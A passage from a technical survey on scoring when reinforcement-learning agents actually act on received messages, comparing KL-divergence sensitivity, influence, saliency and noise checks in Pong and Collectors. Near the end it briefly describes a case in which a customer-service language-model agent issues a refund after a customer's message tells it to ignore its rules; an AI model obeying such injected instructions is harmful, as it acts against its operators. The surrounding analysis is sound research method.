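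The mutual information also cannot exceed the uncertainty about which message the speaker will send. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, that uncertainty is only 0.11 nats. If the speaker always sends A in this situation, both are zero, even if B would make the listener do the opposite. Lowe and colleagues list CIC as both sufficient and necessary for positive listening, but this case shows that it is not necessary. The problem may be common in trained agents, since training often makes a speaker more certain about what to send. CIC could then fall while the listener comes to depend more on the channel.

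Jaques and colleagues use a related score, which they call influence. It is the KL divergence of the listener's distribution, given the message it actually received, from its average distribution over the messages the speaker might have sent:

I(t) = D( π(o_t, m_t) ‖ Σ p(m′) · π(o_t, m′) ).

Here p(m′) is the speaker's probability of sending m′, and the sum includes the actual message. The researchers add up the values for multiple listeners, so an analyst interested in one listener would need to keep its value separate. Averaging the influence over the speaker's possible messages gives the mutual information.

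When Jaques and colleagues trained speakers with this influence as a reward, the part of each network that chooses moves received only the game's reward, so a listener could ignore messages that did not help it. In Cleanup, one of their two games, training worked best when the part that chooses messages received only the influence reward. Agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more reward in the game. Over 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in the other game, Harvest. The researchers take this as evidence that the messages contained useful information. The correlations support that view, but some settings may have trained better agents, which both listened more and earned more.

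They also call influence "sparse in time", since above-average values were rare. They attribute this to listeners acting on a message only when it benefits them, but part of the sparsity may come from the score itself. Suppose the two agents reach the coordination timestep 100 times. The speaker sends A about 98 times, with an influence of 0.0006 nats each time. It sends B once, with an influence of 1.72, and C once, with 0.094. The average is 0.019, so influence is above average in only 2 of the 100 cases, even though the listener's response to each token never changes. The largest KL divergence over the alternatives would be at least 1.08 nats in all 100 cases, so computing it for the same episodes would help distinguish selective listening from rare messages.

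The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all actions. It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. At the coordination timestep, token B moves 0.70 from up to down, so the L1 distance is 1.40. KL divergence depends much more on very unlikely actions. Suppose there are only two actions. If the probability of one drops from 0.05 to one in a million, the L1 distance is 0.10 and the KL divergence is 0.49 nats. If it drops from 0.55 to 0.50, the L1 distance is still 0.10, but the KL divergence is only 0.005 nats. The L1 distance is therefore worth reporting too when an analyst wants to know how much the listener's behaviour would visibly change. Jaques and colleagues found that their influence reward worked about equally well with other measures of distance, but that finding concerns training and does not mean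 that all measures pick out the same timesteps.

A change in the most likely action is even easier to interpret. This measure suits agents that always take their most likely action, because no other shift in the probabilities would affect their next move. It discards too much information for agents that sample their actions. For example, token C lowers the probability of "up" from 0.80 to 0.60 without changing the most likely action, while a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as a change.

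One can also count how many alternative messages change the listener's behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* defines positive listening with sensitivity s to mean that at least s other messages would change the policy output. If any difference counts, both timesteps in the example have a sensitivity of 2, since neural networks rarely give exactly the same output for different inputs. If only divergences above 0.02 nats count, the coordination timestep has a sensitivity of 2 and the quiet one a sensitivity of 0. Unlike the maximum, the count shows whether the listener distinguishes many messages or reacts to just one.

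### When a different action makes no difference

All of these scores treat a change of action as important in itself. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) point out in *Finding the Weakest Link* that a different action may lead to a similar outcome. They study how vulnerable groups of agents are to message tampering, and they weight each action by how much worse it is than the best one, according to the agent's estimates of future reward.

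An analyst can use the same idea to estimate the expected reward the listener would lose by acting on the wrong message. Suppose that at the coordination timestep the estimated reward is 5 for up, 3 for stay and 1 for down. The listener's expected reward is 0.80 · 5 + 0.15 · 3 + 0.05 · 1 = 4.5 after A and 1.7 after B, a loss of 2.8. Suppose instead that both balls have just bounced off and are flying away, but the listener's probabilities are the same. The estimates might then be 5 for up, 5 for stay and 4.9 for down, and the loss would be 0.07. The KL divergence is 1.53 nats in both cases.

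The estimates should come from the run with the original message, because with B in its channel the listener may be wrong about where its partner is going, and its estimates would reflect that error. The estimates also have to be accurate, which Standen and colleagues assume for their well-trained agents. These agents learn a separate estimate for each action. PPO, which Wolff and colleagues used, usually learns a single estimate for the whole situation, so the analyst would have to train an additional network or re-run the episode with each action. For these reasons, expected reward works better as a second score for timesteps with large action shifts than as a replacement for the KL divergence.

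### Moves, replies and memory

A message can change three outputs of a listener: the move it makes in the environment (decisive listening), the message it sends next (communicative listening) and the information it stores for later (private listening). The student in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* has all three outputs. At each timestep, its network takes in an observation, the latest messages and its memory, and outputs a guess, a message and an updated memory.

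That game also shows why the distinction matters. In the first part of an episode, a teacher and a student see the same numbers one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. Then the teacher alone sees one of the numbers and sends a symbol for it, and the student has to guess the number. Only this last guess counts. The symbols in the first part can be essential, but the student can only remember them at that point, so a score based only on its guesses at those timesteps could be close to zero.

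Communicative listening matters most when agents pass messages on. Suppose an agent relays messages from one agent to another. Replacing its incoming message might hardly affect its own movement but completely change what it sends. Vyaltsev and colleagues' agents do something similar over four rounds of messages before every move. A message in the first round can affect the receiver's intent and its next message, but the receiver moves only after the fourth.

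The KL divergence works for both moves and replies. If the network chooses its reply after its move, the two are not independent, so the divergence for the reply has to be averaged over the moves the agent might make. Wolff and colleagues excluded outgoing messages when they calculated saliency, which would have been sensible for the KL divergence too.

Memory requires a different measure because it is a list of numbers, not a set of probabilities. The distance between two memory states has no natural unit, since a network could use numbers ten times larger and behave identically if its later layers scaled them back down. The analyst therefore needs a reference distance, such as how far the memory usually moves from one timestep to the next. Even a large change shows only that the message affected the memory, and the agent may never use that information. Agents without memory, like those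 in Pong and Collectors, cannot show private listening.

### How much a threshold lets through

Wolff and colleagues give no derivation for their threshold of 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two distributions is D, no action's probability can differ between them by more than √(D/2). For D = 0.02, the limit is √0.01 = 0.10. So at a timestep just below the threshold, replacing the message could still change an action's probability by up to 10 percentage points.

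Shifts close to this limit occur. If an agent has two actions and the probability of one falls from 0.50 to 0.41, the KL divergence is about 0.016 nats, and the timestep does not count as critical. One such shift may not matter much, but over 20 timesteps with a shift of about 0.10 each, the agent would choose differently about twice.

The inequality works in only one direction, so a score above the threshold does not guarantee a large shift. Suppose an action's probability falls from 0.003 to one in a million. The KL divergence is 0.021 nats, so the timestep counts as critical even though the agent would rarely have taken that action anyway. This is another reason to report the L1 distance.

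An analyst can also base the threshold on the largest shift they can accept missing. To catch every shift of more than 0.05, the threshold has to be 2 · 0.05² = 0.005 nats.

### A threshold from agents that have nothing to listen to

Pinsker's inequality relates a score to behaviour, but it does not reveal what scores to expect from a listener that does not use the channel. In recorded replay the score has no measurement noise, but it does have a background level, because training rarely removes every trace of a useless input. An analyst can estimate this level by building a null distribution, which is the range of scores that occur when there is nothing to find. The scrambled training that Lowe and colleagues used provides suitable agents:

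1. Train several listeners with the same network and the same task, but put random tokens in their channel throughout training.
2. Score their episodes with exactly the same replacement messages and the same score as for the real agents.
3. Write down the highest score in each episode.
4. Set the threshold so that 95% of these highest scores fall below it.

If no real communication takes place, only about 1 episode in 20 should contain a timestep above the threshold. Using the highest score per episode matters because episodes are long. If the threshold were instead set so that 99% of individual timesteps fell below it, about 8 timesteps in an 800-timestep episode would still exceed it by chance.

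The comparison is imperfect because listeners trained on random tokens cannot coordinate. Their episodes will tend to be shorter, and they may rarely reach the situations in which the real agents communicate. Feeding them the real agents' stored observations, together with random tokens, makes the lengths equal, but some of those observations may be unfamiliar to them, which could raise the background level. Computing the threshold both ways would show whether this makes a difference.

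The null distribution also has to use the same set of messages, because the maximum score over 255 alternatives tends to be higher than the maximum over 3, even for a listener that ignores the channel. Wolff and colleagues used a threshold of 0.02 nats for every message length, so if they tried all possible messages, longer messages probably reached it more easily.

A score above the background level may still be too small to matter. If the null distribution gives a threshold of 0.0005 nats, a score of 0.001 indicates a real effect of the message, but by Pinsker's inequality that effect can change no action's probability by more than about 0.02. A timestep should therefore count as critical only if its score exceeds the background level and the shift in action probabilities is large enough to be of interest.

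Reporting results for several thresholds shows how much depends on this choice. The shares of critical timesteps below are for two imaginary listeners.

| Threshold (nats) | Largest shift it can miss | Listener 1 | Listener 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 12% | 61% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 8% | 1% |

A study that used only the threshold of 0.08 would find the two listeners almost identical. For the first, the share of timesteps above the threshold hardly changes as the threshold rises, so most timesteps have either a very low score or a very high one, and any threshold in between picks out nearly the same timesteps. The second has scores at every level, so the threshold determines whether it counts as listening rarely or most of the time. For such an agent, it is better to publish the whole curve of share against threshold than a list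 of critical timesteps.

Wolff and colleagues report that the exact cut-off for their saliency measure did not qualitatively affect their results, but they don't say whether the same is true of the 0.02 nats value.

### Gradients as a first pass

Replacing messages becomes expensive when there are many messages, many speakers or a large network. Some cheaper checks can narrow down where to look.

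The simplest method uses only the listener's weights. Lowe and colleagues note that the message cannot affect the agent if all the weights connecting it to the network's first layer are zero. But a message can also have no effect when these weights are not zero. In their matrix games, the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, although the messages had almost no effect. The listener with a weight of 2 for every token shows one way this can happen.

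Gradient saliency is the absolute value of the derivative of an output F with respect to an input x_i, |∂F/∂x_i|. One backward pass through the network gives this value for every input, whereas trying all the messages of length four in Collectors takes 256 runs. This made it practical for Wolff and colleagues to check 10,000 consecutive timesteps at regular intervals during training. They scaled the saliency values at each timestep to between 0 and 1 before applying their cut-off of 0.8.

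This scaling makes the measure less useful for finding critical timesteps. If the scaling covers all of the listener's inputs, as it seems to, the most influential input at each timestep gets a value of 1. A message input above 0.8 is then nearly as influential as the strongest input at that timestep. The measure could therefore count a timestep as important when no input has much effect, and miss one at which the message has a large effect but a ball's position has an even larger one.

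The cut-off is also harder to interpret for longer messages. A single token in Pong takes up three inputs, one for each entry of its one-hot vector, and three tokens take up nine. If each input independently had a 5% chance of exceeding 0.8 by accident, at least one would do so 14% of the time for one token and 37% of the time for three. Wolff and colleagues expect such accidents mainly at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random, because saliency is sensitive to noise.

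Gradients can also miss the largest effects. Suppose a listener's preference for up is 10 after token A and −10 after token B, so it almost always goes up after A and down after B. Swapping the tokens gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats. But the probability of up after A is already 0.99995, so a tiny change to the input hardly moves it, and its gradient is only about 0.0005. Taking the gradient of the preference itself, before the network converts it into a probability, avoids this failure.

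Wolff and colleagues mention integrated gradients as a more robust alternative. This method averages the gradient over many inputs between a baseline and the actual input, which takes more computation. The baseline is often all zeros. In a channel of tokens, no speaker sends the blends of zeros and tokens in between, so the method can bring back the problem of off-distribution inputs.

Standen and colleagues also use gradients to rank the messages an agent receives from several others and to pick out timesteps. In almost all of the scenarios they tested, choosing messages by this ranking had a similar or greater effect on the agents than choosing them at random. Their methods as a whole, which also choose the agent and the timestep, improved on the alternatives in half of 30 scenarios. So gradients can help decide which messages to examine first, but they are too unreliable to rule any out.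 An analyst who uses them to make a shortlist should also replace messages at a random sample of the remaining timesteps, to estimate how many critical ones the shortlist has missed.

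## Checking the selected timesteps against task performance

A score above the threshold shows that a different message would have changed the listener's action probabilities, but the change may not affect the game, for example when both balls are flying away. To test whether the messages affect success, an analyst can disturb them at chosen timesteps, let the game continue, and see how often the agents fail.

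### The noise check

Wolff and colleagues ran this test, the noise check, under four conditions. They added noise to the channel at no timesteps, only at timesteps scoring below 0.02 nats, only at timesteps scoring above 0.02 nats, or at all timesteps. They compared average episode lengths across the conditions. In both games, a missed ball or target ends the episode, so longer episodes mean better play.

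Unlike the score, the noise check requires running the game again. After the first message is replaced, the game departs from the recorded episode, so the list of critical timesteps from that episode no longer applies. The analyst has to compute the score at each timestep of the new game, using the message the speaker has just sent, to decide whether to deliver that message or replace it. Wolff and colleagues do not describe this step or specify whether their noise consisted of random tokens.

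The results can form several patterns:

| Noise below threshold | Noise above threshold | Noise everywhere | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Harm | About the same harm as above | The score found the timesteps at which messages affect success |
| No harm | No harm | No harm | Messages may change actions, but not success |
| Harm | Harm | More harm than either alone | Some timesteps that matter fall below the threshold |
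| No harm | No harm | Harm | The agents can recover if some of the messages get through |
| Harm | No harm | Harm | The score picked out the wrong timesteps |

Noise replaces messages only at timesteps below the threshold, so the agents receive real messages only at the critical timesteps. If they still play as well as before, they need only those messages.

### Results in Pong and Collectors

The published averages, in timesteps per episode, are as follows:

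| Game | Tokens per message | No noise | Below 0.02 | Above 0.02 | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1 | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
| Pong | 2 | 814.9 | 809.6 | 438.8 | 427.4 |
| Pong | 3 | 876.3 | 845.9 | 379.3 | 436.7 |
| Collectors | 1 | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Collectors | 2 | 187.0 | 180.5 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| Collectors | 3 | 144.7 | 150.6 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Collectors | 4 | 99.4 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

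Six of the seven rows roughly fit the first pattern. In Pong, noise at timesteps below the threshold shortened episodes by 1% to 5%, while noise at timesteps above it shortened them by 46% to 57%. In Collectors with one to three tokens, noise at timesteps above the threshold shortened episodes by 60% to 80%, almost exactly as much as noise at every timestep.

For Collectors with one token, the text of the paper reports a fall from 272.7 to 38.2, but the table has 231.1 and 47.0. The paper does not explain the difference. Both sets of figures show a large drop (86% and 80%), so the main finding does not depend on which is right.

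The games are easier to compare by failure rate, measured in misses per timestep. If every episode ends in a miss, this rate is one divided by the average episode length. With one token, noise above the threshold nearly doubled the rate in Pong, from 1.2 to 2.3 misses per 1,000 timesteps, and raised it to about five times its original value in Collectors, from 4.3 to 21.3.

These drops probably overstate how much the information in the messages helps. Wolff and colleagues write that the Collectors agents did worse with noise than agents trained without a channel. Those agents have learned to manage without messages, but agents trained with a channel act on whatever arrives, so noise both deprives them of useful information and sends them to the wrong place.

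The researchers also point out that performance never fell to chance level, even with noise at every timestep, and take this as support for their view that the agents act on messages only when necessary. This support is weak because they do not report the chance level, and if the noise consisted of random tokens, a third of the one-token messages in Pong would have been correct by luck.

### The row that does not fit

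In Collectors with four tokens, noise at timesteps below the threshold added 14.5 timesteps to the task, noise at those above it added 16.0, and noise at every timestep added 23.2. The first figure contradicts the paper's description of performance as nearly stable when the noise falls below the threshold.

These agents may hardly use the channel. Among the Collectors agents, they had the shortest episodes without noise but the longest with noise everywhere. If noise had added as many misses per timestep as it did for the one-token agents, their average episode length would have fallen to 37, not 76.2. Their messages also seem to contain less information. Wolff and colleagues trained small classifier networks to tell from the messages which target each agent was heading for. Accuracy was about 66% with four-token messages and 78% to 79% with shorter ones. Light use of the channel would explain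 why the total harm is small, but not why it splits so evenly between the two sides of the threshold.

Chance could explain the even split. The tables have no error bars, and the paper doesn't report the number of training runs or how many episodes each average covers. If agents fail at a constant rate, the standard deviation of episode length is about equal to its mean. The standard error of the difference between the averages of 99.4 and 84.9 would then be about 13 timesteps with 100 episodes per condition, and about 4 with 1,000. Chance could easily produce a gap of 14.5 with 100 episodes, but probably not with 1,000.

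Other rows suggest that chance variation is considerable. In Collectors with one token, noise below the threshold lengthened episodes by 25.3 timesteps, more than the drop in the four-token row. In Pong with three tokens, the agents lasted 57 timesteps longer with noise everywhere than with noise only above the threshold, though there is no obvious reason why additional noise would help.

The score may also have missed some sensitive timesteps. The published formula takes the maximum over the tokens in the vocabulary, not over whole messages, so it may cover only a few of the 256 possible four-token messages, and the noise could include messages that the formula left out. But the same problem applies to three-token messages, which have 64 combinations, and noise below the threshold did no visible harm there.

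Finally, the four-token agents may have many timesteps with scores just under 0.02, each allowing a small shift in the action probabilities. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations. Trying all 255 alternative messages at each timestep would test whether the score missed anything, and repeating the check with a threshold of 0.005 would show whether the harm comes from timesteps with scores just under 0.02.

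### How much of the result is built in

Part of the main finding follows from how Wolff and colleagues chose the timesteps. They selected timesteps at which the message hardly affects the action, then found that changing the message there does little harm. Their agents have no memory, and by Pinsker's inequality, a score below 0.02 means that none of the messages tried can change an action's probability by more than 0.10. If the noise consists of those same messages, it cannot change the listener's action much either.

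Small shifts can add up, so the result is not guaranteed. Suppose 800 timesteps of a Pong episode fall below the threshold. If noise shifts the probabilities by the full 0.10 each time, the listener will make a different move about 80 times. With shifts of 0.02, as at the quiet timestep in the three-action example, it will do so about 16 times. The results for Pong suggest that these stray moves have little effect on the agents' performance, perhaps because an agent usually has time to correct one wrong move of its paddle.

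How much a small shift can cost also depends on how much the actions differ in value. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, derive a limit on this. If the action distribution moves by a small KL divergence D, the expected outcome can change by at most about

√(2 · D · V),

where V is the variance of the actions' values under the original probabilities. (The theorem measures the divergence of the new distribution from the old one, while the sensitivity score does the reverse, but for small shifts the two are nearly equal.) Take the earlier example in which up, stay and down are worth 5, 3 and 1, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The variance is 1.15, so a shift of 0.02 nats can cost about 0.2. If the balls are flying away and the values are 5, 5 and 4.9, it can cost less than 0.01. If all actions are equally good, V is zero and no shift can do any harm.

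The harm from noise at timesteps above the threshold is more informative, because the selection does not guarantee that the affected moves matter for the game. But interpreting it requires knowing what share of timesteps exceeded the threshold, which the paper does not report. If the share was 5%, a small part of the channel accounts for nearly all of its value. If it was 70%, the noise replaced most of the messages, so the result should resemble that of noise at every timestep. The share may also differ between conditions, because noise can push the agents into situations where they need to coordinate more often.

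### A stronger check

The most useful addition would be a control that adds noise at the same number of randomly chosen timesteps. If 10% of timesteps exceed the threshold, the analyst also runs games with noise at a random 10%. Noise at the critical timesteps should do clearly more harm than noise at the random ones. High scores tend to come in short bursts, so the random timesteps should be grouped into bursts of similar length, because ten wrong messages in a row may send a paddle to the wrong end of the wall, while ten scattered ones may only make it wobble.

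Even with this control, the extra harm from noise at critical timesteps could come from the larger number of moves it changes, since the score selects timesteps where noise is likely to change the listener's move. To rule this out, the analyst can match the number of changed moves instead. Suppose noise at the critical timesteps changes 30 moves per 1,000 timesteps. In this new control, the analyst lets the real messages through but forces a different move on the listener at 30 random timesteps per 1,000. If this does as much harm, the critical timesteps are no more important to the game than any others. If it does much less, the messages affect the listener's moves at timesteps when the choice of move matters more than usual.

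The replacements should include messages shuffled from other episodes as well as random tokens. If shuffled messages reduce task performance as much as random tokens do, the drop comes from receiving the wrong message. If they reduce it much less, unfamiliar input may have caused a good part of the original drop.

All of these comparisons need confidence intervals. If the standard deviation of episode length is about equal to its mean, detecting a 5% difference with 80% probability takes around 6,300 episodes per condition. For Pong, that is about 5 million timesteps, under 1% of the 600 million that Wolff and colleagues used to train the agents. Starting the games in every condition from the same initial positions may reduce the number of episodes needed.

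The analyst should repeat the whole check for several trained pairs of agents and report how much the results vary between them, because pairs trained from different random starting weights may use the channel differently. Ten thousand games with one pair give a precise result only for that pair.

### Methods that look for timesteps critical to reward

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tries to find the timesteps that matter for an agent's reward, whichever part of its input the agent uses. It collects many episodes of a trained agent and fits a model that predicts the final reward from the observations and actions. A recurrent network summarises each timestep, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how related data points vary together, captures similarities between timesteps and between episodes. A linear regression then predicts the reward, and its weights indicate how important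 each timestep is. The method needs no access to the agent's network, but it changes nothing in the game, so a timestep may get a high weight merely because it is correlated with success.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, to determine at each timestep whether the agent follows its policy or takes a random action. The mask learns to randomise as many actions as possible while keeping the agent's total reward about the same. The critical timesteps are those at which it lets the agent follow its policy. In Pong, these occur when the ball approaches the agent's paddle. While the ball is moving towards the opponent, the agent can move at random without much risk.

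Cheng and colleagues forced the agent to take random actions during a stretch of the episode that contained as many of the selected timesteps as possible, then let it finish the game normally. They did this for 500 episodes per agent, with stretches covering 10% to 40% of the episode, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In a separate test, they attacked the agent at the 10% of timesteps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask, 63 with EDGE, and 0.4 with a method that ranks timesteps by their estimated future reward. Every method chose the same share of timesteps, so differences in the amount of disturbance cannot explain these results, but the noise check has no comparison of this kind.

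*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which uses a later version of the method, provides a precedent for the random control. It compares restarting an agent's training from states that a mask marks as critical with restarting from randomly chosen states. The agents improved more when training restarted from the states the mask marked.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to several agents, which share what they learn about critical states during training. Over three runs in Pong, randomising actions at the selected timesteps reduced reward by 15.1%, compared with 12.4% for StateMask. The text describes this drop as the smallest of all the methods, but the table shows that it is the largest, and there is no control with random timesteps. The methods also seem to have used differently trained agents, so the larger drop may reflect a difference between the agents rather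 than a better choice of timesteps.

Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and using software tools. *CARL* (2025) examines 294 states of an agent that searches the web to answer questions. At over half of them, choosing the action again had almost no effect on the outcome. At around 10%, the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and reruns all later steps, looking for replacements that make the run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also changes single steps, for example in a run where a customer-service agent issues a refund after a customer's message tells it to ignore its rules. The refund step follows mechanically from a decision one step earlier, so that decision is the one to fix.

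Chen and colleagues point out that in tests of this kind, an outcome can vary even if the action under study makes no difference, because later steps also involve chance. In one of their trials, a model faced a request it could not yet fulfil because the necessary tool was missing. It correctly declined in every run they kept, yet the reward still varied between 0 and 1, depending on what happened afterwards. To correct for this, they sample several actions from the same starting point, replay the continuation several times for each, and subtract the variation that remains when the action stays the same.

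They then tested whether the method selects useful timesteps. In tasks where a tool was missing at first, it selected the model's response after the tool became available. Training on that response raised accuracy from 14% to about 28%, while training on the response from before the tool became available lowered it to 9.5%.

The same procedure would work for a communication channel. The analyst restores the game to one timestep, delivers token A in some continuations and token B in others, and compares the average results. This tests directly whether the message at that timestep affects success. However, it takes many more games than the sensitivity score and requires a simulator that can return to a stored state.

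### Critical to reward, but not because of the message

The reward-based methods cannot replace the channel test, because a timestep can be critical to reward even if the message does not affect the agent's action there. At the quiet timestep in the three-action example, a random move may lose the game, so StateMask could mark that timestep as critical even though its sensitivity score is close to zero.

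The two kinds of critical timestep may also occur at different moments of the same play. The agents might agree on who takes which ball while the balls are still far away, which would produce high sensitivity scores early on. The moves that decide whether they catch the balls come later, and a reward-based method could give those moves most of the credit, even though they would have gone wrong without the earlier messages.

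An analyst could combine the approaches by training a mask that randomises messages instead of actions. It would learn to replace as many messages as possible without reducing the reward, and the messages it kept would be the ones the agents need. This method would not need a threshold on action probabilities. The results could still be ambiguous if the speaker repeats itself. If any three of ten identical messages are enough to send the listener to the right ball, the mask can replace the other seven, and its choice of which three to keep is arbitrary. Cheng and colleagues also warn that StateMask can overlook timesteps whose good and bad effects on the reward cancel out, and a mask for messages would have the same weakness.

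## What a spike or a flat line does not show

A spike in the sensitivity score means some other message would have changed the listener's action distribution at that timestep. A flat line means none of the messages the analyst tried would have changed it much. Neither shows what the agents were telling each other or whether the messages helped, so researchers need further tests to answer those questions.

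### What the messages mean

If swapping token A for token B sends the paddle down instead of up, the swap still does not show what A meant to the listener. A could mean "I am going down", "I am near the bottom" or "the lower ball is mine", and in ordinary play these will often be true at the same time.

To find out what the messages contain, Wolff and colleagues trained their classifier networks on the recorded timesteps that scored above 0.02 nats. In Pong, the classifiers had to predict which agent was higher up the wall. In Collectors, they had to predict which target each agent was moving towards five timesteps after sending its message. One classifier received only the messages of both agents, and another received one agent's full observation, including the message channel. The accuracies on separate test data were as follows:

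| Game | Tokens per message | Messages only | Full observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1 | 0.683 | 0.882 |
| Pong | 2 | 0.724 | 0.933 |
| Pong | 3 | 0.714 | 0.931 |
| Collectors | 1 | 0.789 | 0.955 |
| Collectors | 2 | 0.779 | 0.948 |
| Collectors | 3 | 0.786 | 0.944 |
| Collectors | 4 | 0.655 | 0.933 |

In Pong, guessing which agent is higher would be right half the time if each is higher equally often. A classifier that reads the messages does better, but not by much. If its errors are spread evenly over the two answers, its predictions remove 10% to 15% of the uncertainty about which agent is higher.

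The agents can't see each other, so neither can report who is higher, but each could report its own height. Suppose a token encodes which third of the wall the paddle is in, and the two heights are independent and evenly spread. The paddles are in different thirds two thirds of the time, and then the tokens show which is higher. Otherwise a guess is right half the time, so the overall accuracy is 0.83. With two tokens per message, the agents could report ninths of the wall and reach 0.94. The measured accuracy is lower and barely rises with message length. This may be because the paddles are closer together at critical timesteps than the calculation assumes, but more likely the messages are about something only loosely related to height, such as which ball each agent is going for.

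The accuracy from the full observation is harder to interpret. It may be high because the message and the rest of the observation together reveal the answer, or because the rest of the observation reveals it alone. Wolff and colleagues note that an agent near one ball can expect its partner to be near the other. The agent's own height is also a clue. If the agents' heights are independent and evenly spread, an agent that guesses it is higher whenever it is in the upper half of the wall, and lower otherwise, is right 75% of the time, more often than the classifier that had only the messages.

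The researchers think it less likely that the observation alone is enough. They used only timesteps at which the message affected the agent's behaviour, and they reason that a message matters when the situation is ambiguous. But it may be unclear what the listener should do even when it is fairly obvious who is higher. A third classifier, trained on the observation without the message, would show whether the observation is enough. If it reached 0.87 in Pong with one token, the message would add almost nothing to the 0.88 in the table.

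Even a perfect classifier would show only that the messages contain a piece of information, not that the listener uses it. To find out what a token means to the agents, the analyst can create situations in which each possible meaning predicts a different token. For example, the speaker's paddle could start near the bottom of the wall with both balls about to land in the upper half. If the speaker sends the token it usually sends from low positions, the token probably indicates the paddle's position. If it sends the one that usually precedes a move up, the token probably indicates an upcoming move. The analyst can then deliver each token to the listener in the same situation and see which meaning fits its response.

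### Whether the decision mattered

A message can change an agent's action even when the choice makes almost no difference. For example, *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2020) introduces agents that save bandwidth by not sending a message close to their previous one. Each message has one number per action. The listener adds these numbers to its own estimates of the actions' values and takes the action with the highest total.

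| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old message | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| New message | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Total with the old message | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Total with the new message | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

The new message is so similar to the old one that the speaker doesn't send it. The listener therefore takes action 2, but would have taken action 1 if it had received the new message. Zhang and colleagues call this a wrong selection. By the agents' own estimates, action 2 is worse than action 1, but only by 0.1.

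The size of this spike depends on how the agent converts values into probabilities. A common method, softmax, makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(value/T), where T is the temperature. With the same 0.1 difference in value, the two messages give action distributions that are 0.005 nats apart at a temperature of 1 and about 10 nats apart at a temperature of 0.01, where the agent nearly always takes the best action.

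Zhang and colleagues reduce such reversals by training the agents to widen the gap between their two highest totals. The wider gap makes the choice more stable but not more important in the game.

An analyst can test importance by forcing each of the two actions from the same stored state and comparing the games' outcomes. Comparing value estimates instead takes less computation. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) describes a version for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. A second network learns which small disturbance of an expert's action would most reduce the estimated chance of success, and a state is critical if the reduction is large. To apply this to a channel, the analyst would use the change in action that a replacement message causes instead of the worst disturbance.

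Chen and colleagues include a similar requirement in their formal definition of a critical state. The best action must be better than the average action of a reference policy by a set margin. In the bandwidth example, a policy that chose evenly between the first two actions would fall only 0.05 short of the best, so the state would count as critical only if the margin were very small.

This test is needed even when the agent is undecided, because the decision may still be important. In *CARL*, the agent spread its probability more evenly over the actions in the states where its choice affected the outcome most. An even split can mean that the options are equally good, or that one is much better and the agent can't tell which.

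A spike can also come entirely from actions that the listener did not take. Suppose the listener stays still with probability 0.60 after either token, but moves up with probability 0.35 and down with probability 0.05 after one token, and the reverse after the other. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.58 nats. If the listener stayed still in the recorded episode, the token does not explain that action, because staying still was equally likely after either token.

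Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found this problem in maps of which pieces affect a chess program's choice of move. In one position, the program moves a bishop to trap the opponent's rook and queen. Removing a certain black pawn does not affect the value of this move but makes a different bishop move more attractive, so earlier methods highlight the pawn. The paper's method, SARFA, gives a piece a high score only if removing it makes the chosen move less attractive relative to the other moves and hardly changes how those moves compare with each other.

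"Explain Your Move", the paper that introduced SARFA, reports a study in which forty players tried to solve chess puzzles with or without a saliency map. The players solved 57% of the puzzles with no map, 72% with SARFA's maps and 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. So an explanation that highlights the wrong things can leave people with worse results than no explanation.

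For a channel, the simplest remedy is to report the KL divergence together with the change in the probability of the action the listener took. SARFA is less suitable because it lowers the score when a change favours one particular alternative, and a coordinating message should make one particular action more likely. At the coordination timestep of the three-action example, token B moves most of the probability from up to down, which would reduce the SARFA score from 0.82 to 0.63.

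### Whether the message was informative or helpful

A speaker that sends token A at every timestep of every game tells the listener nothing. Unlike CIC, the score can still spike, because the listener may act differently when given a token that the speaker never sends. To see whether the messages are informative, the analyst has to study the speaker, for example by moving a ball that only the speaker can see and checking whether the speaker's message changes.

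An informative message may still be unhelpful. The score is equally high whether the actual message sent the listener to the right ball or the wrong one, because it measures only the distance between two action distributions. Only re-running the episode from that timestep with each message can show whether the actual one helped.

Disturbing the channel throughout a game shows only whether messages help on average, and even that depends on what replaces them. In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained agents did significantly worse over 100 trials when random values or zeros replaced their messages. The paper concludes that the communication is meaningful and contributes to success. But bad messages can mislead agents that have learned to act on messages, as they did in Collectors. The experiment shows that the agents do better with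 their own messages than with random values or zeros. Showing that communication helped would require a comparison with agents trained without a channel.

Shuffling real messages is more informative about content. When Vyaltsev and colleagues shuffled messages among the agents in their grid mazes, the success rate fell even though all of the original messages were still in use. So the agents needed messages that fit their own surroundings, not just plausible ones.

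### When a flat line hides a channel in use

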